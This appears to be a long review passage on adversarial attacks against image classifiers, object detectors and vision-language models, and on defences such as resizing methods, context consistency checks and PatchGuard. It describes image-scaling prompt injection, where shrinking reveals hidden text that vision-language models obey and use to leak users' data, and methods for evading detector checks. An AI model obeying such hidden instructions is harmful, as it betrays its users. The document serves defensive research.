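On CIFAR-10, the attack worked best when it was designed against a copy of the defence that used an average instead of CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax passes on one layer's score and discards most of the others, so its gradient carries little information about how to fool the layers as a group. An average includes every layer, and images that fooled the averaging copy usually fooled the real defence too. Hiding the gradient may also account for some of the gain in an earlier experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, in which ten separate networks kept 22% robust accuracy with both CrossMax subctractions but at most 4% with either one alone.

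Fort replied to the first version of the rebuttal that it had attacked a small demonstration model. When he attacked a stronger model within the limit, it kept over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. That is about half of what adversarial training achieves. Zhang and colleagues used the published code because the larger models were not available.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because people misread the altered images too. At a lecture, he showed the audience two such images with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and that a sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images, both tiny, and few labels to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes in their own adversarial images resembled the new class.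 They also pointed to ME-Net, an earlier defence that had little robustness even though its gradients looked meaningful to people.

### What shrinking throws away

Most image classifiers take images of one fixed size, so the system around them has to shrink anything larger. Suppose it shrinks a 672 × 672 photograph to 224 × 224, turning each 3 × 3 block into one pixel. Plain linear interpolation mixes the pixels nearest to the centre of each block. Here the centre falls exactly on the middle pixel, so the method copies it and discards the other eight. An attacker can therefore control everything the model receives by changing only the middle pixels, which are one ninth of the photograph.

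Xiao and colleagues used this weakness in 2019 to hide one picture inside another. A person looking at the full-size image sees the outer picture, but the model receives the hidden one once the image is shrunk. The attacker needs to know the shrunken size and the shrinking method, but nothing about the model itself.

With vision-language models, the hidden image can contain written instructions. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed text when a system shrank them. The models followed the text as if the user had written it. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and API, and on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. In some cases it sent a user's private data to the attacker. SecurityWeek reported that someone using a command-line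 tool may never see the shrunken image that contains the text. A later Black Hat Europe talk about the work extended the idea to other automatic conversions, including changes to audio.

### Smaller changes for query attackers

A hidden picture usually differs greatly from the one around it, and a defender can look for that difference. An adversarial perturbation is much fainter. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) hid perturbations in the pixels that remain after shrinking, using query attacks that rely only on the model's final label.

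Gao and colleagues chose each random trial change at the model's small image size, then worked out which change to the large image would produce it. They tested this on ImageNet photographs with a typical change of at most about 0.7/255 per value.

| Attack | Success after 10,000 queries | Success after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| On the 224 × 224 image | 33% | 53% |
| On the 672 × 672 image, ignoring the shrinking | 36% | 60% |
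| On the 672 × 672 image, designed for the shrinking | 74% | 90% |

Larger images helped the attack little until it took the shrinking into account. Once it did, its success rate after 10,000 queries against a model that judges whether a person's mouth is slightly open rose from 10.8% with 224 × 224 images to 59.6% at 672 × 672 and 90.4% at 1,120 × 1,120. The limit on the typical change per pixel value was the same at all three sizes.

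These results closely match the calculation based on skipped pixels. The median L2 change was about 5.2 at all three sizes because the attack had to alter the same number of pixels that rescaling keeps, by the same amount. Spreading that change over 9 or 25 times as many pixels makes the root-mean-square change per value three or five times smaller.

The method also worked on Tencent's commercial image analysis interface. With 3,000 queries per image, which cost $1.18, the attack success rate rose from 21.8% to 51.7%. The advantage applies to the L2 norm and to how noticeable the changes are to a person, but not to the L∞ norm, because each pixel that survives rescaling still has to change by as much as before.

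### Which ways of resizing remove the problem

The safest way to shrink an image is to give every pixel in a block equal weight. As with the images enlarged by copying pixels, moving the average of a 3 × 3 block then takes three times the L2 change needed when only the middle pixel is used. Equal weighting also makes it impractical to hide a whole picture, because moving a block's average by 100 through its middle pixel alone would take a change of 900, and pixel values only go up to 255.

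Gao and colleagues tested five of other researchers' defences against hidden pictures. Three look for signs of tampering, for example by shrinking and enlarging the image and comparing the result with the original, but they missed the faint perturbations. A fourth replaces each pixel that the shrinking will use with the median of its neighbourhood. This stops hidden pictures because an attacker has to change many pixels to move a median far, but fewer to move it slightly. After 20,000 queries, attacks succeeded 67% of the time with the median filter, compared with 90% without it and 53% for attacks on the small image.

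The fifth defence uses a randomly chosen neighbour instead of the median. On average, this gives every pixel equal weight, and Gao and colleagues could not gain any advantage by exploiting the shrinking step, even with full knowledge of the model.

| Before the image reaches the model | Hidden picture | Hidden perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic shrinking that skips pixels | Works | Works |
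| Tests for signs of a hidden picture | Fails | Works |
| Median filter | Fails | Works, with a smaller advantage |
| Random filter | Fails | No advantage from shrinking |
| Equal average of each block | Impractical | No advantage from shrinking |

Whether a rescaling method is safe depends partly on how the software implements it. Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* lists nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic shrinking as methods that Trail of Bits' tool can exploit. But in some software, the bilinear and bicubic methods use a wider area of the original image the more they shrink it, so they skip fewer pixels or none.

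A system can also refuse large images instead of shrinking them. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends this, along with showing users exactly what the model receives and asking them to confirm sensitive actions. Refusing large images gives up the extra detail that was supposed to make the model more robust. Even a perfect resizing method only removes the advantage an attacker gains from the resizing step. An ordinary adversarial perturbation that is strong enough to survive averaging still works as well as it would on the small image.

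### Pictures that change with size

Careful averaging doesn't protect against a picture whose coarse shapes show one thing and fine detail another. In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make such pictures automatically, taking the coarse shapes from one description and the fine detail from another. One example looks like a guitar at full size and a dog when small. People see the same switch, so the small version isn't an adversarial image in the usual sense. It is still dangerous if a model classifies the small version after a person has seen only the large one.

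Yu and colleagues made 512 × 512 pixel images and reduced them to 64 × 64. They counted a success when a classifier gave the large image one intended label and the small image a different intended label. Success rates for five ImageNet classifiers ranged from 43.6% to 71.4%. When the small image also had to resemble a particular photograph of a dog, the rates ranged from 42.6% to 77.1%.

The classifiers' normal resizing usually did not cause the switch. They shrank the 512-pixel pictures to between 224 and 384 pixels and still gave the large version's label 65% to 90% of the time in the first experiment. The attack depends on something else shrinking the picture much further first, such as a website that stores small copies or a camera that records a distant object with few pixels. In those cases, a model that received the full-size picture would usually give it the same label as a person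 looking at it would.

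## Checking a model's answer against the scene, earlier frames and other sensors

Resizing and cleaning an image are attempts to remove a perturbation before the model sees it. A defender can also check the model's answer afterwards. A context consistency check is a second system that compares the answer with the rest of the scene, earlier frames or another sensor, and raises an alarm if they disagree. For example, if a model reports a boat on a pedestrian crossing, something has probably gone wrong, however the attacker altered the pixels. The check gives the model no extra information for its own decision.

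These checks catch most attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Against attackers who knew about them, checks that used only the same image as the model have done badly, while one that also used the car's speed did much better.

Most of the research concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. An attacker may want a detector to mislabel an object, miss one, or report one that isn't there.

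### Learning what usually surrounds an object

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check called SCEME for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain objects and then labels each region. SCEME works in five steps:

1. Faster R-CNN describes each region by a list of numbers, its features. SCEME adds one more region that covers the whole scene.
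2. SCEME links every region to every other and updates each region's features using the rest. It gives more weight to some regions than others, depending on their position, size and content. During training it randomly blanks out some of a region's own features, which forces it to rely more on the surroundings.
3. Components called gates control each update. Their values determine how much of the region's old description to keep and how much of the incoming information to use, so they record how the region relates to its surroundings. The region's features and these gate values together form its context profile.
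4. A separate autoencoder for each class learns what that class's profiles normally look like. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it.
5. When the detector labels a new region, SCEME sends the region's profile to the autoencoder for that label. If the rebuilt profile differs too much from the original, SCEME raises an alarm.

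A two-number profile shows why an autoencoder for one class rebuilds profiles from another class poorly. Suppose that for speed-limit signs the second number is always twice the first. The autoencoder then needs to store only one number, and it rebuilds (3, 6) exactly. A stop sign with the profile (3, 1) doesn't fit this pattern. The closest point that does is (1, 2), so the reconstruction error is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. If an attacker makes the detector call that stop sign a speed-limit sign, the large error reveals the attack.

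There is also an autoencoder for background. When an attacker hides a person, the detector labels the person's region as background, but the region's profile still looks unlike that of ordinary background.

### How often the alarm is right

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two standard sets of photographs: PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes and about two objects per picture, and MS COCO, with 80 classes and about eight objects per picture. For COCO they used the 11 classes with the most examples. The attacker had full knowledge of Faster R-CNN and altered one object at a time, but did not try to evade the check.

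They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, or ROC-AUC. The curve plots the share of attacks detected against the share of clean regions wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random attacked region has a higher error than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For example, if attacked regions have errors of 9, 7 and 4 and clean regions have errors of 5, 3 and 2, the attacked region has the higher error in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89.

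The table gives the scores for SCEME and for a version whose autoencoders saw only the region's features, without the gate values.

| Attack | VOC, features only | VOC, full profile | COCO, features only | COCO, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, faint perturbation | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Hidden object, faint perturbation | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| False object, faint perturbation | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
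| Wrong label, stickers | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Hidden object, stickers | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| False object, stickers | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

Nine of the 12 scores for the full profile were above 0.95, while a leading detection method that ignores context scored between 0.54 and 0.78. The stickers were added digitally to the photographs, so these results do not cover printed stickers seen through a real camera.

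The gate values added at most 0.08 to the score, so much of SCEME's success may come from the appearance of the region rather than its surroundings. The two are hard to separate, because in a deep network even the features of a single region depend on much of the picture.

The gate values mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. Li and colleagues made 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN mislabelled. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean regions, SCEME detected 54% of the altered signs, compared with 33% for the features alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figures were 74% and 64%, and at 10% they were 93% and 91%.

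Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If an attacker has altered one region in 10,000, the strictest of these thresholds would raise about ten false alarms per 10,000 regions and catch the attack about half the time. That is roughly 19 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Predicting each object from the others

SCEME depends on the internals of Faster R-CNN, so a defender who changes the detector must retrain SCEME. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using only the detector's final list of objects. Its check, SCENE-BERT, treats the list as a sentence. Each word combines an object's label with its position on a 3 × 3 grid, so the 20 VOC classes give a vocabulary of 180 words.

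SCENE-BERT uses a language model trained on ordinary scenes to fill in missing words. To check a new picture, it hides each object in turn and has the model predict that object from the others. An object's score is the model's confidence in the detector's label, and the picture's score is the lowest object score.

This example shows how the check might work on a street scene with a car, a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. The check raises an alarm if the lowest confidence falls below 0.05. The confidences are invented.

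| Covered object | No attack | Stop sign relabelled "speed-limit sign" | Stop sign relabelled "traffic light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Person | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Crosswalk | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sign | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Lowest | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Alarm | No | Yes | No |

The false speed-limit sign makes the crosswalk look less likely and sets off the alarm, because such signs rarely stand at crossings. The check misses the false traffic light because it fits the scene about as well as the stop sign did. A real speed-limit sign near a crossing would also set off the alarm.

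The table gives Yin and colleagues' results, again as ROC-AUC but for whole pictures instead of regions. YOLO is another widely used detector.

| Check | Photographs | Detector | Wrong label | Hidden object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| SCENE-BERT | VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| SCENE-BERT | VOC | YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
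| SCENE-BERT | COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| SCENE-BERT | COCO | YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

SCENE-BERT was barely better than chance at detecting attacks that hid an object in a COCO image. These images contain many objects, and a street scene with one pedestrian missing still looks normal. This is a serious weakness for self-driving cars, where missing a pedestrian may be the most dangerous error.

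SCENE-BERT also missed plausible swaps, such as a bus relabelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these do less harm, since a vehicle would avoid hitting either one. That argument holds for buses and cars, but not for a stop sign and a green traffic light, which can appear in similar places and call for opposite actions.

### Attacking the detector and the check together

Neither of these tests included an attacker who tried to get past the check. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study by largely the same group, tested SCEME against such an attacker.

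Such an attacker has two technical problems. The detector's label determines which autoencoder does the checking, so the test can change while the attack is under way. The autoencoders are also separate from the detector, so the attacker cannot simply follow one gradient through both. ADC gets round this in three stages:

1. It alters the image with ordinary gradient steps until the detector gives the wrong label.
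2. It leaves the image alone and adjusts the context profiles directly, until the autoencoders can rebuild them with little error.
3. It alters the image again so that the detector produces both the wrong label and profiles close to the adjusted ones.

No pixel value changes by more than 10/255 in total. In the tests, SCEME's threshold was low enough to flag 10% of clean photographs, which is already more false alarms than most users would accept. Below, an attack counts as successful only if it fooled the detector and passed any check that was used. These success rates are calculated from the published rates for each part.

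| Photographs and goal | Ordinary attack, no check | Ordinary attack, with check | ADC, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong label | 97.0% | 19.3% | 80.2% |
| VOC, hidden object | 98.6% | 29.7% | 86.0% |
| VOC, false object | 90.5% | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| COCO, wrong label | 93.1% | 11.1% | 72.7% |
| COCO, hidden object | 97.3% | 10.9% | 68.6% |
| COCO, false object | 78.1% | 15.1% | 57.1% |

The check cut the success rate of ordinary wrong-label attacks on COCO from 93.1% to 11.1%. Most of that protection disappeared once the attacker took the check into account, but having to pass it still lowered ADC's success rate by 12 to 29 percentage points compared with an ordinary attack on an unprotected detector.

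Keeping SCEME's weights secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a separate detector and autoencoders on different photographs, then used them to build the attack, still succeeded on VOC 81.3% of the time at getting objects mislabelled, 73.9% at hiding objects and 65.6% at adding false ones.

Confining ADC to the target's own area of a VOC picture cut its success rate from 80.2% to 59.2% for wrong labels and from 65.7% to 32.9% for false objects. When ADC could alter the full picture, it sometimes also changed what the detector reported in the surroundings to match the false result. In one photograph, it made the detector report a car as a TV monitor and part of the car park as a table, although the attacker had specified only the monitor. An attacker with a sticker on a single sign cannot alter the surroundings so easily.

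### Building a false scene that fits together

ADC needs a copy of the checking method. But many checks rely mainly on which objects appear together, and an attacker can learn that from any large set of labelled photographs. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) used this to plan a whole false scene without querying the target.

One simple check accepts a list of objects only if every pair in it has appeared together in some training photograph. If an attacker gets a crosswalk labelled as a boat, the check detects the attack when there is a stop sign nearby, because boats and stop signs did not appear together in the training photographs. The attacker therefore also gets the stop sign labelled as water, which leaves a plausible list of a person, a boat and water.

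An attacker can usually choose from several plausible lists of labels. Cai and colleagues first measured how often PGD could make a surrogate detector mistake each class for every other class, and picked the new labels that were easiest to reach. They then built one perturbation for the whole image and tried it on detectors they had not used to build it.

The table gives results for 500 VOC photographs, each with two to six objects, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. The ranges cover three other detectors.

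| Labels of the other objects | Surrogate, 10/255 | Other detectors, 10/255 | Surrogate, 30/255 | Other detectors, 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 30.4% | 14–18% | 35.4% | 27–31% |
| Left alone | 48.2% | 14–20% | 66.2% | 34–38% |
| Chosen to fit | 70.6% | 23–28% | 93.0% | 49–57% |

Cai and colleagues compare their method mainly with the first row, but random labels are a poor baseline because they often clash with each other. Changing only the one object is a more natural comparison. At 30/255, this succeeded on other detectors about a third of the time, presumably because the new label often fitted the scene anyway. Planning the other labels as well raised the success rate by 15 to 22 percentage points.

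Every figure in the table counts an attack as successful only if it passed the check, and Cai and colleagues give no rates without the check, so their results cannot show how much it alone protected the detector. The test also favoured the attacker because both sides used the same record of which objects occur together. A defender with a different record, or one that included size and position, might catch more of these scenes. The higher budget of 30/255 is nearly four times the usual 8/255 and easier for a person to notice.

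### Comparing a frame with earlier ones

A video gives the defender more than one picture of the same scene. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses earlier frames to build a substitute for the current one. It estimates how far each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame, adds a little random noise to that estimate, and shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly. The substitute shows nearly the same scene but contains none of the current frame's pixels, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values is missing or out of place. AdvIT then runs the model on both versions and flags the current frame as adversarial if the answers differ greatly.

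The ROC-AUC was between 0.97 and 1 in tests on pixel labelling, human pose estimation and object detection. It stayed that high even when the attacker also altered the earlier frames, with a separate perturbation for each. Larger perturbations were harder to catch. With a budget of 32/255 and one earlier frame, the ROC-AUC for object detection fell to 0.84, but using five earlier frames raised it to 0.95.

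Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack and reported that the detection rate stayed almost the same. According to their formula, this attacker changes only the current frame. The substitute's pixels come from an earlier frame that is already fixed, so the attacker can influence the substitute only by distorting the estimate of movement.

A sticker on a car, however, appears in every frame and moves with the car, so AdvIT would carry it into the substitute along with everything else. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, noting that patches designed to work on any frame can look consistent over time.

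### Motion that does not match the label

A self-driving car's software follows each object from frame to frame and records the position, height and width of its bounding box. Man and colleagues' own check, PercepGuard, feeds this record, but no pixels, to a small network that predicts the object's class from the box's shape and movement. If the network predicts "car" and the detector predicts "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

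The network wrongly flagged about 5% of objects in real driving videos. Five frames were enough for a decision, which Man and colleagues equate with 0.17 seconds for a camera that records 30 frames a second. But their test videos had only five frames a second, so those frames covered about a second of movement.

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can try to change the shape of the bounding box as well as the label. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the car in front hardly seems to move in the following car's camera. If an attacker makes its box tall and narrow, the car in front could pass for a pedestrian seen from a stationary vehicle. The following car's own speed reveals the attack, because no pedestrian can keep pace with a car at 30 mph.

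Man and colleagues therefore also gave the network the car's own speed, from its speed sensor, and the object's relative speed, from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They tested this version on simulated drives. In every row of the table, the attacker tries to get a car classified as a person using a patch of 60 × 60 pixels in a 416 × 416 image.

| Information used by PercepGuard | Attacker | Wrong label | Caught by PercepGuard | Overall success |
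|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, real videos | Ignores PercepGuard | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Boxes, real videos | Knows about it | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Boxes and speeds, simulation | Knows about it, controls the camera image | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Boxes and speeds, simulation | Also controls LiDAR | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Boxes and speeds, simulation | Also controls the speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
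| Boxes and speeds, simulation | Controls all three | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The fall from 12.6% to 0.6% may be partly due to the switch from real videos to simulated ones, so the rows for the simulation are easier to compare with each other. Success rose from 0.6% to 13.3% once the attacker could falsify the car's own speed, so much of the protection came from the speed reading. It was useful because the attacker could not change it by altering the picture. LiDAR mattered less, probably because the changing size of the box already shows whether an object is getting nearer.

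The same pattern appeared when Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could alter everything except the sky. PercepGuard caught only 42% of the attacks when it used boxes alone, but 97% when it also used the speeds. Multiplying the share of wrong labels by the share that went undetected gives attack success rates of about 51% and 3%, although the paper reports 62.7% and 1.9%.

Man and colleagues also tried the attacks on the road, with a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck or a projector in the car behind it. PercepGuard, using the car's speed, caught 43 of 45 attacks. In both misses, the screen showed pictures of people while the vehicles were moving at about 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The optimised patches covered only 20 × 20 pixels, a size at which adaptive attacks rarely worked in the digital tests either. They estimate that a screen large enough for the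 60 × 60 attack would cost around $40,000.

Other groups have reported weaker results for PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 of 0.781. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. If PercepGuard had caught 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms on equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences, its F1 would have been 0.97.

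PercepGuard is also weak against attacks that leave an object's label unchanged. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's box slightly, so that the car mispredicts where the object is heading. PercepGuard flagged 4 of the 400 attacked scenes. It also has no box to check when an attack makes the detector miss an object entirely.

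A later method also looks at the parts of an object. For a person, it estimates the body's pose and checks whether the pose changes as a real person's would. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that an attacker who knows about this check needs perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

### Distance from two cameras

A picture of a pedestrian on a screen may look real to one camera, but two cameras together can measure depth and show that the picture is flat. Their images can also be compared directly. *AD²* (2026) proposes a network that checks for mismatches between the overlapping views of a car's left, centre and right cameras, and between successive frames.

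Two cameras side by side see a nearby object in slightly different positions. The shift between the two pictures, known as the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a disparity of 10 pixels means the object is 12 metres away.

To find the disparity, the software must match each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. Stripes make this ambiguous because they look alike. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a disparity of 15 or 5 pixels instead of 10. The object then seems to be 8 or 24 metres away.

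Attackers can use simple visual patterns to make vehicles and robots misjudge distance, according to the University of Florida's September 2026 report *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then seemed close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

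The group studied the distance estimates rather than a check based on them, and the university's announcement gives no success rates. But a check that relied on those estimates would repeat their errors. An attacker could use a pattern to make a flat picture seem to have depth, or to make a real object look suspicious. Unlike a car's speed sensor, a second camera records the same surfaces that the attacker can paint, cover or light up.

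To defend conventional algorithms, Rampazzi's group added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing the wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle.

### Vision-language models as judges

SCENE-BERT covers only the classes in its training lists. A large vision-language model could check a much wider range of scenes if a defender gave it the picture and the detector's answer and asked whether they fit. It might, for instance, accept a boat on a road if the boat is on a trailer. But it would process the same altered pixels as the detector, so a perturbation that transfers between models, as Zhang and colleagues' did, might fool both. Giving the model only the list of objects would avoid this problem, but a false list could still pass if its objects plausibly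 belong together.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) test whether a vision-language model's responses fit each other, rather than whether its answer fits the scene. They compare an image with a collection of general descriptions and record how strongly CLIP-style models match it to each one. An attack may produce a convincing match with the wrong description but leave an odd pattern across the rest. They train a small classifier to detect those patterns, as well as matches that change too much when the image is slightly altered. They report strong detection of the attacks used in training and weaker but still substantial detection of new ones.

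### Unusual scenes and single objects

A check based on past scenes will flag anything unlike them. Under the pair rule that Cai and colleagues used, a real boat on a trailer at a stop sign would set off the alarm if no training photograph showed a boat with a stop sign. The defender can add photographs until the pair counts as normal, but an attacker can then get a crosswalk labelled as a boat without having to change the stop sign too.

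With a 5% false-alarm rate, PercepGuard would raise about ten false alarms in a drive past 200 objects. Man and colleagues trained it on American videos and warn against using it unchanged in Britain. They recommend sending an alarm to the car's planning software as a warning, rather than making the car ignore the object. This matters because most alarms would be false, and a pedestrian flagged as "inconsistent" would usually be real.

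An alarm can also point to the wrong object. In one of Li and colleagues' pictures, an attack on a horse changed the context profile of the person beside it, and SCEME flagged the person as well. They found this was rare.

When a picture contains only one object, there may be nothing to compare it with. A list with one object always passes the pair rule, and Yin and colleagues left single-object pictures out of their tests of SCENE-BERT. SCEME can still use the object's appearance, the background, and whether overlapping regions agree. As the number of objects rose, its detection scores stayed level or fell, then improved. PercepGuard needs only the object's movement, and it caught over 98% of ordinary attacks regardless of how many other objects were present.

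More objects also made the task harder for ADC, because it had to keep more of the scene consistent. An attacker who can choose the location would do better to target a lone stop sign on an empty road than one at a busy crossing.

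## Giving the model more of the scene or a written question

Most modern object detectors already use an object's surroundings to identify it. This makes them more accurate on ordinary pictures but lets an attacker change the answer without touching the object. Vision-language models can also take context as text, and early results suggested that a written question or description made them much harder to fool. Much of that protection came from attackers ignoring the question or from text that gave away the answer, and better-trained image encoders have helped far more.

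### How the surroundings reach the answer

In a convolutional network, each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer before it, often 3 × 3. After two such layers a unit depends on 5 × 5 pixels of the image, and after three on 7 × 7. The area grows faster if some layers shrink the image. This area is called the unit's receptive field. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the receptive field of the final units in ResNet-50 as 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the 224 × 224 images the network usually receives. Almost any part of the picture can therefore affect a final unit, though pixels near the centre of the receptive field have much more influence than those near its edge.

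Fast detectors such as YOLO also process the whole picture once, then predict boxes and labels for each cell of a grid. Some older detectors ran a network separately on each region, which kept the surroundings out of the decision, but they were slower and less accurate.

### A patch in the corner

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) pasted a 100 × 100 patch into the top left corner of 416 × 416 photographs. The patch covered less than 6% of the image and none of the objects under attack. For each of 20 classes, they optimised one patch to make the detector YOLOv2 miss objects of that class in any photograph.

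They measured average precision, which is 100 when a detector finds every object of a class and reports no false ones. The patches lowered the mean over the 20 classes from 76.9 to 56.2. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79 to 30 and for trains from 88 to 42, while the score for dining tables hardly changed. A white square or random noise in the same corner made almost no difference.

Saha and colleagues then tried several ways of making the detector rely less on context, and built new patches against each version.

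| Detector | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Penalty for influence from outside the object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| 1 × 1 filters in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Training on objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial training with patches | 70.5 | 50.5 |

The penalty worked best. During training, it discouraged each detection from depending on features outside its own box. This nearly halved the damage and lowered the score on clean pictures by less than a point. The patch kept part of its effect because features inside the box still depend on some pixels outside it.

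The 1 × 1 filters stop the receptive field from growing in the later layers. They made the corner patch useless, but the detector lost 17 points on clean pictures, partly because smaller filters reduce what the network can learn. The detector with the penalty scored higher, even with a patch in the picture.

Two simpler defences failed once the attacker knew about them. Blurring the picture raised the score under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but patches trained with the blur in place brought it down to 53.3. A separate network recognised 98% of the original patches but only 6% of patches that were also trained to fool it.

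### Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

Xiang and colleagues used small receptive fields to prove that certain images are safe from any patch up to a given size. Their defence, PatchGuard, is designed for an attacker who can put any pixels into one square patch anywhere in the image, including on top of the object. The defender needs to know only an upper limit on the patch's size.

PatchGuard can use BagNet-17, a relative of ResNet-50 whose final units each depend on 17 × 17 pixels. For a 224 × 224 image, these units form a 26 × 26 map, and each of the 676 positions has a score for every class. A patch p pixels wide can affect a square of positions at most w wide, where

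w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

Here r is the width of the receptive field and s is the distance between neighbouring fields. A patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide, and BagNet-17's fields are 8 pixels apart, so w is 6. The patch can affect at most 36 of the 676 positions.

An ordinary network averages the scores, so a patch can determine the prediction by producing a few very large ones. PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero. Then, for each class separately, it finds the w × w window with the highest total score, removes it and adds up the remaining scores. In this invented example, the map has six positions in a row and the patch controls only the second.

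| Scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Plain sum | Sum without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no patch | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| Speed limit, no patch | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Stop sign, with patch | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Speed limit, with patch | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 105 | 5 |

With the patch, the plain sums are 105 for "speed limit" and 13 for "stop sign", but PatchGuard still outputs "stop sign", by 9 to 5. A subtler patch would do no better, because PatchGuard always deletes the window with the most evidence for the wrong class, and so removes at least as much as the attacker added. That leaves the wrong class with at most the evidence it had outside the patch, which is 5 here.

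The defender can therefore check a clean image without running any attack. For each possible position of the patch, the defender assumes that the attacker wipes out all the evidence for the right class there, and that PatchGuard then deletes the strongest remaining window. If the right class still scores highest at every position, no patch of that size can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. Unlike robust accuracy measured with a particular attack, it can't fall when someone invents a better attack.

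The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for ImageNet and for ImageNette, a subset with only ten of its classes.

| Largest patch, share of image | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 94.8% | 83.0% |

An undefended ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but a patch covering 3% of the image made it wrong 99.9% of the time. Almost all of PatchGuard's loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive field, since BagNet-17 without masking reaches only 56.5%. Shrinking the field below 17 pixels doesn't help. On ImageNette with 3% patches, certified accuracy was 82.1% for fields 33 pixels wide, 83.0% for 17 and 79.8% for 9.

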